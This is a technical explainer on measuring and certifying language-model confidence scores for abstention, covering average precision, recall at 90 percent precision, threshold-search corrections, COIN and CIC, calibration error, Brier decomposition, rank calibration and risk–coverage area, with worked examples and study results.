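The running example has an AP of 0.897 and six correct answers, so the binomial interval is 0.65 to 1.14, which exceeds the maximum of 1. The logit interval stays below 1 and runs from 0.39 to 0.99. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of AP/(1 − AP), adding and subtracting 1.96/√(M × AP × (1 − AP)), and converting the two ends back. With 600 correct answers and the same AP, the binomial interval narrows to about 0.87 to 0.92, which is still wide compared with the one-point differences that papers often report.

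Boyd and colleagues tested these intervals on simulated data where they knew the true area. The intervals from both formulas contained it at least 95 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals did so less often on small samples, but approached 95 percent as the data grew. Intervals from ten-fold cross-validation, which computes AP separately on ten parts of the data, did worse, sometimes containing the true area less than 75 percent of the time. Both resampling methods use smaller effective samples, which make estimates of the area more biased.

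Their coverage results are for data with 10 percent positives, so the formulas may not do as well for a language model that is right 80 percent of the time. They also recommend a bootstrap that keeps the numbers of positives and negatives fixed. For a language model, this leaves out the uncertainty about accuracy, which affects AP, so resampling whole questions seems better. To compare two scores on the same answers, an evaluator should use the same resampled questions for both and look at the difference.

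### Searching over thresholds

The 29-answer rule no longer keeps the chance of a false pass below 5 percent if the evaluator tries several thresholds and keeps whichever passes. If true precision is just under 90 percent at every threshold, a threshold that accepts 29 answers passes by luck 4.7 percent of the time, and one that accepts 100 passes 2.4 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of the two passes is 6.4 percent, and trying more thresholds raises it further.

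The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed 5 percent by the number of thresholds tested. With 100 candidate thresholds, each must pass at 0.05 percent. That requires 73 accepted answers without an error instead of 29, or at most 1 error in 100 accepted answers instead of 4. *I-CALM* (2026) uses this correction to set thresholds on the uncertainty that GPT-5 mini reports about its own answers.

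Fixed-sequence testing is less demanding because it tests each threshold at the full 5 percent level. The evaluator starts at a strict preset threshold, moves to the next looser one only after a pass, and stops at the first failure. The search can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad one tested passes, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. In the two-threshold example, the 29-answer threshold must pass before the evaluator tests the other, so the chance of a false certificate stays at 4.7 percent.

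In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested a baseline without a correction. It tried 100 thresholds and took the loosest one that passed a test, at 95 percent confidence, for an error rate of at most 10 percent. They ran 500 trials on three small models with 1,172 school science questions, each time setting the threshold on a random half of the questions and checking it on the other half. Test error exceeded 10 percent in 9 to 11 percent of the trials, about twice the 5 percent allowed.

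The uncorrected search is a more likely cause than the small calibration set, which they blame. The test they used is valid at any sample size, and a small sample makes it stricter. Their count overstates the problem somewhat, because a test half of under 600 questions can have more than 10 percent errors by chance even when the true error rate is below 10 percent.

### COIN and CIC

Two methods from 2026 turn this reasoning into a procedure for language models: COIN, from Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *COIN*, and CIC, from *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* by Dong and Shinnou. They share the same steps:

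1. Set aside a calibration set of questions, have the model answer them, and record a confidence score and a grade for each answer.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them.
3. Turn the two counts into an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. Choose the loosest threshold whose bound is within the operator's limit. If there is none, report that the limit is out of reach.
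5. On new questions, give only the answers that pass this threshold.

The guarantee is that the true error rate among accepted answers is within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, over random draws of the calibration set. It assumes that the calibration questions and the new questions are drawn at random from the same source.

Both methods offer two versions of the bound, Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest true error rate that would give at least a 5 percent chance of seeing as few errors as were observed. It is 8.9 percent for 4 errors in 100 and 10.2 percent for 5, which gives the same limit of 4 errors as above. The Hoeffding bound adds √(ln(1/0.05) / 2n) to the observed error rate, where n is the number of accepted answers. It is quicker to compute but much looser. With no errors, it needs 150 accepted answers to certify 90 percent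 precision, while Clopper–Pearson needs 29.

Step 4 is the weak point in both papers. CIC's theorem fixes the list of thresholds in advance and applies the Bonferroni correction. Its experiments drop the correction, on the grounds that the error rate changes nearly steadily with the threshold and that fixed-sequence testing therefore applies. But the published algorithm tries every calibration score in turn, continues after failures and keeps the last threshold that passes. The theorem does not cover this uncorrected search.

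COIN's formula requires every stricter threshold to pass as well. Read literally, it would never certify a useful threshold, because a threshold that accepts a single correct answer has an upper bound of 95 percent on its error rate. Starting the sequence at a preset threshold that accepts enough answers would fix this. Elsewhere the paper describes taking the loosest threshold that passes, and says that a nearly steady error rate makes a correction unnecessary. The two-threshold example shows that a correction is still needed, because precision there is constant and the search's guarantee still fails.

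*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with several of the same researchers, shows a related failure in a method called LEC. LEC aims to keep the error rate within the limit on average over calibration sets. With a 10 percent limit, each correct accepted answer adds 0.1 to a reserve and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. LEC picks the loosest threshold that leaves a reserve of at least 1. The paper gives an exact example, with ideal random sampling, in which this rule exceeds the limit.

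Their remedy certifies a safe threshold on separate data and then allows a short search beyond it. For example, suppose the safe threshold accepts half of all questions with a 4 percent error rate, and the error limit is 10 percent. With 1,000 calibration answers, their formula limits the search to at most 33 more answers. This adds little coverage, and the guarantee still holds only on average, not for each threshold the method might return.

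### How the two methods performed

Dong and Shinnou tested CIC on seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy as the score and 100 random splits of the data. The table gives averages for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, with a 10 percent error limit and the Clopper–Pearson bound. The last column is calculated from those averages using the identity that links recall, precision, coverage and accuracy.

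| Model | Accuracy | Error among given answers | Coverage | Approximate recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.2% | 9.2% | 86.5% | 94% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 81.8% | 9.2% | 83.9% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8% | 9.2% | 76.6% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9% | 9.0% | 60.8% | 76% |
| Vicuna-13B | 65.3% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 19% |

These figures are a held-out counterpart of R@P90, and they are encouraging for the stronger models. But an average error below 10 percent does not confirm the guarantee, which is about how often a threshold's error exceeds that limit. For Qwen2.5-14B, the standard deviation across splits was 0.7 points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, test error exceeded 10 percent in perhaps one split in eight, partly because of noise in the test half.

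With a stricter limit of 5 percent, CIC found a threshold for Vicuna-13B in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average error in those 14 was 5.5 percent. This is consistent with a valid guarantee, because splits with no threshold count as successes. When a target is barely attainable, an operator who gets a threshold therefore has less assurance than the stated confidence suggests.

In its headline result, COIN kept 85 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers on CommonsenseQA with a 15 percent error limit, 36 points more than an earlier method called conformal alignment. The paper calls this share "power", a word Dong and Shinnou use for coverage. Average test error was 14.2 percent with half of the data in the calibration set and 13.1 percent with only a tenth, so the method was appropriately stricter when it had less calibration data.

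Another of its results suggests that test error exceeded the limit in some trials, which the averages do not show. With Vicuna-13B and a 25 percent limit, the Hoeffding version had a power of 0.92 and the Clopper–Pearson version 0.79, even though the Hoeffding bound is always looser and so can never accept more answers on the same data. The likely explanation is the scoring rule, which sets power to zero in any trial where test error exceeds the limit. If this rule explains the 13-point gap and both versions used the same splits, the Clopper–Pearson version must have exceeded 25 percent error in at least 13 of its 100 trials.

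### Target calibration error

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, measure directly how far a chosen threshold misses its target. For each error limit from 5 to 30 percent, they take the loosest threshold that meets the limit on a calibration set, without any safety margin, and record the error rate on a test set. The target calibration error (TCE) is the average absolute difference between the two:

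TCE = average over limits α of |test error at the threshold chosen for α − α|

Expected calibration error, by contrast, compares stated confidence with accuracy and involves no threshold.

They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and open-ended medical exam questions (MedicalQA). The scores included semantic entropy over ten samples, the output of a probe (a small classifier on the model's internal activations), and a combination of the two. The table shows a few of the results, with bootstrap standard deviations for TCE.

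| Model and questions | Score | AUROC | TCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.752 | 0.215 ± 0.149 |
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | Probe | 0.752 | 0.074 ± 0.038 |
| Qwen3 4B, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.844 | 0.045 ± 0.009 |
| Qwen3 4B, TriviaQA | Combined | 0.910 | 0.077 ± 0.032 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MedicalQA | Combined | 0.789 | 0.657 ± 0.077 |

On TriviaQA, Gemma's two scores have the same AUROC, but thresholds on semantic entropy miss their targets by three times as much as thresholds on the other score. For Qwen, the score with the higher AUROC has the worse TCE. Phillips and colleagues conclude that a high AUROC does not ensure reliable abstention at strict error limits.

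They trace the failure to confident errors. When all ten samples agree, semantic entropy is zero whether the shared answer is right or wrong, and no threshold can separate answers with the same score. If 20 percent of these answers are wrong, the system cannot get its error rate below 20 percent unless it abstains on every question. On BioASQ, the entropy-based scores for Ministral 8B could not bring the error rate below 15 percent at any useful coverage. Adding the probe lowered this minimum because it gave different scores to answers with the same entropy.

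The conclusion about AUROC is sound, and the last section's example with 66 and 67 confident errors shows the same thing. The TCE figures are weaker evidence because each calibration and test set had only about 150 questions. If a system answers half of them with a true error rate of 10 percent, sampling noise in the two sets alone would produce an average miss of about 4 percentage points, as large as the best values in the table.

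TCE also penalizes caution. It counts an error rate 5 points below the limit the same as one 5 points above, and when a system answers nothing, TCE uses the model's error rate without abstention. Gemma gets 83 percent of MedicalQA wrong, and the limits average 17.5 percent, so a system that never answers would have a TCE of about 0.65. The value in the last row is almost exactly the same and probably reflects only abstention. An operator would do better to look at overruns and coverage separately.

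### When the questions change

Everything so far assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions. If the new questions are harder, precision can fall below 90 percent even if the confidence score separates right from wrong answers as well as before, because precision falls with accuracy, as Williams's formula shows. For example, a threshold that keeps 80 percent of the correct answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones has 90 percent precision when accuracy is 69 percent, but only 80 percent when accuracy is 50 percent.

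The score can also get worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Kamath, Jia and Liang studied this in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). They trained BERT, an early language model, to find answers in Wikipedia passages from a dataset called SQuAD. Half the test questions came from SQuAD and half from another dataset, such as one of news or trivia questions. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar half, so its wrong answers there ranked among its correct answers on SQuAD.

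| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% precision | Coverage at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD and a third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The classifier predicted correctness from the lengths of the passage and the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Training it on some unfamiliar questions helped, even though they came from a different dataset than the test questions. These coverages use the best threshold for the mixed test set, so they measure only the damage to the ranking. An operator who had set the threshold on SQuAD would probably have missed the precision target as well.

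More recent studies apply a fixed threshold to new questions. Salem and colleagues varied the mix of easy and hard questions and found that, with a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the 10 percent limit in up to 47 percent of trials. When the mix stayed the same, setting a separate threshold for each difficulty level kept two of the three models within the limit in every trial, but their coverage fell from 85 to 48 percent and from 70 to 48 percent.

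*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested thresholds meant to keep error within 10 percent, with 90 percent confidence, in nine changed settings. Average error was between 4.8 and 6.4 percent for two abstention rules on two models, but 18 of the 108 individual tests exceeded the limit, where a valid guarantee would allow about 11. A threshold that keeps average error within the limit across settings can therefore still exceed it in the setting where an operator uses it.

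Thresholds sometimes hold up fairly well on new questions. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on LongFact, a test of factual accuracy in long answers, and applied them to another such test, FactScore. Averaged over models, error rates were somewhat higher than on LongFact but stayed broadly in line with the limits. This may be because the two benchmarks test much the same skill.

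An operator can find out which of these cases applies by grading a random sample of the answers the system gives to real users, but not by any calculation on the old questions. If the target is 90 percent precision and the sample has 100 answers, 4 or fewer errors are good evidence that the threshold still holds, and 16 or more are good evidence that it doesn't. A result of 5 to 15 errors is inconclusive, and the operator has to grade more answers.

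## Why a well-ranked score can be badly calibrated, and the reverse

Average precision (AP) and recall at 90 percent precision (R@P90) depend only on the order of the confidence scores, so a score can do well on both even if its numbers are useless as probabilities. A score is calibrated if a fraction p of the answers with confidence p are correct. For example, 80 percent of the answers scored 0.8 should be correct.

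Calibration on its own is easy to achieve. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. They also found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), researchers typically judge scores meant for abstention by AUROC or the precision–recall area, not by calibration error.

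### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups of answers. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width from 0 to 1, and takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

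Suppose the model's stated confidence in the running example, C C C W C C W C W W, is 95 percent for the first four answers, 85 percent for the next four and 75 percent for the last two.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | C C C W | 75% | 0.20 |
| 85% | C C W C | 75% | 0.10 |
| 75% | W W | 0% | 0.75 |

ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.27. The model is overconfident in every bin, so ECE equals the gap between its mean confidence of 87 percent and its accuracy of 60 percent.

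The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It requires no bins, and a lower score is better. A correct answer at 95 percent confidence adds 0.05², or 0.0025, and a wrong one adds 0.95², or 0.9025. The average over the ten answers is 0.2825.

When the confidence takes only a few values, the Brier score splits exactly into three terms:

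Brier = (average squared calibration gap) + accuracy × (1 − accuracy) − (spread of the group accuracies)

- The calibration term is 0.4 × 0.20² + 0.4 × 0.10² + 0.2 × 0.75² = 0.1325.
- The middle term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which depends only on the model's accuracy.
- The spread is the average squared distance of each group's accuracy from the overall 60 percent, which is 0.8 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.60² = 0.09. It measures discrimination, meaning how far the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones.

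The three terms combine to give a Brier score of 0.1325 + 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.2825. A model can lower this score by stating confidences that better match its accuracy or by better separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and the score alone does not show which of these improved.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) uses a different split, into outcome noise, score insufficiency and mapping error. Mapping error is the calibration term. Score insufficiency is the loss from giving the same score to answers with different chances of being correct. If half the answers scored 0.8 are certain to be right and the other half are right 60 percent of the time, the score is calibrated at that level, but changing 0.8 to another number cannot separate the two halves.

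Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note that nobody can estimate ECE with guaranteed accuracy without making assumptions about the data. Wide bins let overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out, while narrow bins hold few answers, so their estimates are noisy. With 100 answers spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated score would have a measured ECE of about 0.10 by chance. Their alternative, rankECE, approximates ECE by comparing answers with neighbouring confidence values. Despite its name, it does not measure how well the score ranks answers.

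### Why rescaling leaves both metrics unchanged

An order-preserving rescaling replaces each score s with g(s), where g is strictly increasing, so that a higher score always stays higher and equal scores stay equal. Neither AP nor R@P90 changes:

1. Because g is strictly increasing, s ≥ t exactly when g(s) ≥ g(t).
2. The answers that pass a threshold t on the old scale are therefore the same ones that pass g(t) on the new scale. Lowering the threshold produces the same sets of answers in the same order.
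3. Precision and recall depend only on which answers pass, so the list of precision–recall pairs is the same.
4. AP and R@P90 are calculated from that list alone, so both keep their values.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves the second step and draws the same conclusion for coverage, error rate and AUROC. The proof assumes that the software checks every distinct score as a threshold. A fixed grid of thresholds, like the default in keras3, can violate this assumption.

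Recalibrating a model's scores changes the threshold that gives 90% precision. A system that still answers only when the score is at least 0.9 may then answer far more or far fewer questions, even though AP and R@P90 are unchanged.

Two common recalibration methods, temperature scaling and Platt scaling, preserve the order of the scores. Both convert the confidence c to log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), adjust the log-odds and convert back. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant. Platt scaling multiplies them by one constant and adds another, which preserves order if the multiplier is positive. The constants are fitted to a set of graded answers.

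Shen tried temperature scaling and Platt scaling on the stated confidence of eleven small models, using 200 graded questions per task. Gemma 3 1B got 25.5 percent of the questions right on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling lowered ECE to 0.262 and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030. AUROC stayed at 0.516, barely better than chance, so even after Platt scaling brought the score close to perfect calibration, it was almost useless for deciding which questions to answer.

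Temperature scaling did worse because it can't lower confidence from above 0.5 to below it. It divides the log-odds by a positive constant, so positive log-odds stay positive. A model with 25.5 percent accuracy whose confidence is always above 0.5 will therefore still have an ECE of at least 0.245 after temperature scaling. Platt scaling can also add a negative constant to the log-odds, which can lower confidence below 0.5.

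Isotonic regression, a third method, does not strictly preserve the order of answers because it can create ties. It fits a step function for accuracy that never falls as confidence rises, and it gives all the answers on one step the same score. If the running example's ten answers have ten different scores, fitting the function to those answers produces four levels: 1 for the first three answers, 2/3 for the next three, 1/2 for the next two and 0 for the rest. AP rises from 0.897 to 0.903, while R@P90 stays at 50 percent. In Shen's experiments, isotonic regression reduced the average number of confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, which leaves an operator far fewer thresholds to choose from.

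### Two opposite cases at 60 percent accuracy

Suppose a model gets 60 percent of its questions right. A score of 0.6 for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it can't separate correct answers from wrong ones. If the score is instead 0.99 for every correct answer and 0.98 for every wrong one, it ranks the answers perfectly but is badly calibrated, because it is far too high for the wrong answers.

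| Measure | 0.6 for every answer | 0.99 if correct, 0.98 if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.39 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| AP | 0.60 | 1 |
| R@P90 | 0% | 100% |

The constant score of 0.6 equals the accuracy, so ECE is 0. The Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Because all the answers are tied, the only achievable precision is 60 percent, so AP is 0.6 and R@P90 is 0.

With the other score, a threshold of 0.985 accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones, so AP is 1 and R@P90 is 100 percent. But the mean confidence is 0.986 and only 60 percent of the answers are right. The two score values, 0.99 and 0.98, both fall in the top bin of ten, so ECE is 0.986 − 0.6 = 0.386. Bins narrow enough to separate them would give 0.398, because the slight underconfidence at 0.99 would no longer offset some of the overconfidence at 0.98. The Brier score is 0.6 × 0.01² + 0.4 × 0.98²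 = 0.384.

The Brier score rates the constant above a score that ranks perfectly, even though the constant cannot be used to decide when to abstain. This is reasonable if users read the numbers as probabilities, since "98 percent" on a wrong answer could do real harm, but it is wrong for a system that only compares scores with a threshold.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. A developer who graded a few answers at each confidence level would find that those scored 0.99 are right and those scored 0.98 are wrong. Rescaling the two scores to 1 and 0 would then bring ECE and the Brier score to zero. Rescaling can't make the constant score rank answers better, because it contains no information about which answers are correct.

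*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation with less extreme cases. It has 100,000 questions with ten answers each, and the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The table shows the paper's results for four confidence scores, with AP and R@P90 calculated from the same set-up.

| Confidence score | ECE | Brier | AUROC | AP | R@P90 |
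|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| The question's chance of a correct answer | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 36% |
| 1 or 0 at random, with that chance of a 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0% |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |

The random score has the worst calibration of the four but ranks answers better than the constant score, since it is more often 1 on easy questions. Xia and colleagues use the constant score to show that ECE is not a "proper scoring rule", a measure whose expected value is best only when a forecaster reports the true probabilities. But reporting the average accuracy every time also brings ECE to zero. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, and here it is better for the true probabilities (0.17) than for the constant score (0.25).

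### Reading a threshold from calibrated scores

Calibration gives an operator something that a good ranking cannot, which is an estimate of precision without graded answers. If a score is calibrated, ten answers with a confidence of 0.9 contain nine correct ones on average. The expected number of correct answers in any set chosen by confidence is therefore the sum of the confidences, and dividing by the number of answers gives

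precision above a threshold = mean confidence above that threshold

The operator can sort a batch of new answers by confidence and lower the threshold as long as the mean confidence of the answers above it is at least 0.9. Recall can also be estimated without labels, by dividing the sum of the confidences above the threshold by the sum of all the confidences. The actual precision of a batch will still vary around the estimate by chance.

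Answering only when confidence is at least 0.9 is a different rule. Each of those answers has at least a 90 percent chance of being correct, and most have a higher one, so precision is above 90 percent unless they all have a confidence of exactly 0.9. The second score in the simulation is calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes the difference easy to calculate.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
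|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 19% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 36% | 20% |

An operator who wants 90 percent precision and answers only when the score is at least 0.9 loses almost half of the recall available at that precision. If the scores are calibrated, 90 percent is the minimum accuracy of the answers retained at this threshold, although Shen writes that it "reads as retained accuracy near 90%". Chow's rule sets the threshold at 0.9 when the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error.

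Estimating precision from confidence can also help when the mix of questions changes. Suppose the questions get harder, and the frequency of confidences now falls in a straight line from a peak at 0 to zero at 1. If the scores are still calibrated, a threshold of 0.8 gives a precision of 87 percent. The operator can see this immediately from the mean confidence above the threshold, which has fallen to 0.87, and can restore 90 percent precision by raising the threshold to 0.85. With an uncalibrated score that ranks the answers the same way, the operator would have to grade new answers to detect the drop.

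Calibration often fails to hold on new questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shen found that the best constant for temperature scaling was 0.97 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, which means almost no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. A constant fitted on ARC-Challenge would have left the model badly overconfident on TruthfulQA. Calibration therefore spares the operator from labeling new questions only when they are similar to those used for calibration.

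A system with a low ECE can still be badly calibrated on the questions it answers. If the threshold is at the edge of a bin, the gap between precision and mean confidence above the threshold can be as large as ECE / coverage. With an ECE of 0.03 and a coverage of 90 percent, that is about 3 percentage points. With a coverage of 10 percent it is 30 points, so answers with a mean confidence of 95 percent could be right only 65 percent of the time. A system that answers few questions therefore needs a calibration check on its most confident answers, not just on the whole test set.

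When a score ranks poorly, calibrating it may show that the target is out of reach. If a model is right 60 percent of the time and its score cannot separate right from wrong answers, the calibrated confidence is about 0.6 for every answer, so none passes a strict threshold. Shen tested this on the 22 combinations of model and task. After Platt scaling, several had an ECE of 0.03 or less, but a test at 95 percent confidence certified an error rate of at most 20 percent for only three combinations and at most 10 percent for none. Certification was difficult partly because each calibration set had only 200 questions.

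### Calibration and ranking across 80 models

Constructed examples show that calibration and ranking can differ, but not how often they do. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, measured both on 80 models, from 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters. The models answered MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The researchers took three confidence scores from each response where they could:

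- the length-adjusted probability of the response's tokens;
- the percentage that the model stated;
- the confidence implied by hedging words such as "probably", as judged by another model, Llama 4 Maverick, with the stated percentage removed.

They calculated ten-bin ECE and AUROC for each score, then used Kendall's rank correlation to see whether models that did well on one also did well on the other. The correlation was generally low, and it was close to zero for scores based on hedging words.

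| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning mode | 88.0% | 0.015 | 0.762 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 91.5% | 0.064 | 0.601 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reasoning mode | 41.5% | 0.389 | 0.793 |
| Gemma 2B | 14.8% | 0.457 | 0.683 |

Phi-4-reasoning has one of the lowest ECEs in the study but the lowest AUROC for hedging words in this table. Qwen3-0.6B is heavily overconfident, yet it ranks its answers better than a model almost 400 times its size.

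The small model's AUROC may be misleadingly high. Tao and colleagues found that small models often failed to follow the required format or gave no sign of uncertainty, and that the judge assigned such responses low confidence. The score therefore partly detected failures to follow instructions. Because many of those responses were also wrong, this raised AUROC without showing that the model could recognize its own errors. This effect probably contributes to the near-zero correlation.

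For stated percentages, by contrast, better-calibrated models tended to rank their answers better. Six small models with an ECE above 0.6 had AUROCs between 0.495 and 0.532, while Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode had an ECE of 0.025 and an AUROC of 0.778. Phi-4-reasoning was again an exception, with an ECE of 0.075 and an AUROC of 0.578. So how closely calibration and ranking are related depends on where the confidence comes from.

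ECE comparisons between models also depend heavily on accuracy. In Shen's study, the median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 percent for every model and task. Larger models had lower ECEs mainly because their accuracy rose towards that fixed level, not because they expressed more doubt. AP also rises with accuracy, so across models like these, AP and ECE would probably be strongly correlated even if calibration and ranking were unrelated. A correlation between ECE and AP would therefore be weaker evidence of a link between calibration and ranking than a correlation between ECE and AUROC.

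### Rank calibration

Some confidence scores have no natural scale. Semantic entropy, for example, has no fixed upper limit, so comparing it with accuracy makes no sense. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed a weaker requirement called rank calibration, under which answers with higher confidence must be correct more often, on average, than answers with lower confidence. Rank calibration doesn't require any particular accuracy at each confidence level.

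For each answer, rank-calibration error (RCE) compares the share of answers with at least as much confidence to the share of answers whose confidence level has at least as high an accuracy. If accuracy always rises with confidence, the two shares are equal. RCE is the average absolute difference between them.

Evaluators sort the answers by confidence into groups of equal size and check whether the groups with higher confidence are also more accurate. The table shows five such groups for each of two scores. The AUROC figures are calculated as if all answers in a group had the same score.

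| Accuracy by group, most confident first | RCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 80%, 85%, 60%, 40% | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| 62%, 61%, 60%, 59%, 58% | 0 | 0.52 |

In the first row, the second and third groups are in the wrong order. Each is out of place by one fifth of the answers, so RCE is (0.2 + 0.2)/5 = 0.08. The second row has a perfect RCE, but its confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

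Rank calibration, like AP, is unchanged by order-preserving rescaling. It concerns the average accuracy at each confidence level, as calibration does, and does not improve when a score separates the levels more widely. In principle, both of the opposite cases at 60 percent accuracy have an RCE of zero. RCE can also use graded quality instead of right and wrong, which suits long answers.

In their 2026 comparison of uncertainty scores, Agnimo and colleagues reported AUROC and RCE, using ten equal-sized groups for RCE. These are some of their results on PreciseWikiQA, a set of short factual questions, averaged over three models.

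| Score | AUROC | RCE |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, with access to the correct answer | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Semantic density | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Number of different meanings among ten samples | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| P(True) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Conditional pointwise mutual information | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Ten groups in random order have an expected RCE of 0.33, the same as the value for P(True) in the last column. Ten groups in fully reversed order have an RCE of 0.50.

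AlignScore has by far the best AUROC and a mediocre RCE. It is a separate model that checks how well one text supports another. Agnimo and colleagues included it for comparison, since it uses the correct answer, and a system that had the correct answer would not need to abstain. The models got only 7 to 14 percent of these questions right, so a good ranking puts nearly all the correct answers in the top one or two groups. The other groups have accuracies close to zero, so their order is mostly noise. If the lower eight groups were in random order, RCE would be about 0.21, close to the reported value.

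A high RCE can therefore come from ranking errors among answers that any sensible threshold would withhold, so AP and R@P90 are better guides for abstention. RCE is more useful when every increase in confidence should mean an increase in accuracy, for example when someone is deciding which of several doubtful answers to check first.

### R-Tuning's claim about calibration

R-Tuning trains a model to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to its answers. Zhang, Diao and colleagues observed that AP rose steadily with model size under R-Tuning but fell at the largest size in two of the four settings under ordinary fine-tuning. They concluded that R-Tuning was "more well-calibrated", but AP measures only how well confidence scores rank answers, so these results are weak evidence about calibration.

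AP cannot support that conclusion. The largest gap on MMLU, 68.9 percent against 51.9, could come entirely from better answers, and the ordinary model could still be the better calibrated of the two:

- the ordinary model is right 51.9 percent of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.519, so its ECE is 0;
- the R-Tuning model is right 68.9 percent of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.99, so its ECE is 0.30.

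Nobody would expect real models to behave like this, but the example shows that the AP scores are also consistent with the opposite conclusion. The same result follows without any assumption about accuracy, because AP depends only on the order of the confidences. Replacing every R-Tuning confidence c with 0.98 + 0.01c would leave AP at 68.9 percent, but the model would then report at least 98 percent confidence in every answer.

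The claim could still be true. Training a model to say when it is unsure might well make its confidence more realistic, and Tao and colleagues' results for stated percentages suggest that good ranking and good calibration sometimes occur together. Testing the claim would require comparing each model's confidence with its accuracy on the same questions, for example by ECE and the Brier score. The result would also depend on how the researchers scaled confidence, because R-Tuning's formula does not ensure that confidence equals the chance of a correct answer. A fair test would therefore first recalibrate both models on the same number of graded answers.

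## How the two metrics compare with AUROC, risk–coverage area and expected cost

Researchers who want one number for a model's answers and confidence scores together usually report neither average precision (AP) nor recall at 90 percent precision (R@P90). They report the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). "Risk" here is the error rate among the answers given, or 1 − precision. The curve plots it against coverage as the threshold falls, and AURC is its average height, so lower is better. For N answers without ties,

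AURC = (1/N) × Σ (error rate among the top k answers), for k from 1 to N

In the running example, C C C W C C W C W W, the ten error rates are 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 2/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10. They add up to 1.886, so AURC is 0.189. Its complement, 0.811, is the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which plots precision against the share of answers withheld.

Like AP, that complement is an average of precision. AP averages precision at the ranks of the six correct answers, which gives 0.897. The complement averages it at all ten ranks, including the four where a wrong answer lowers precision.

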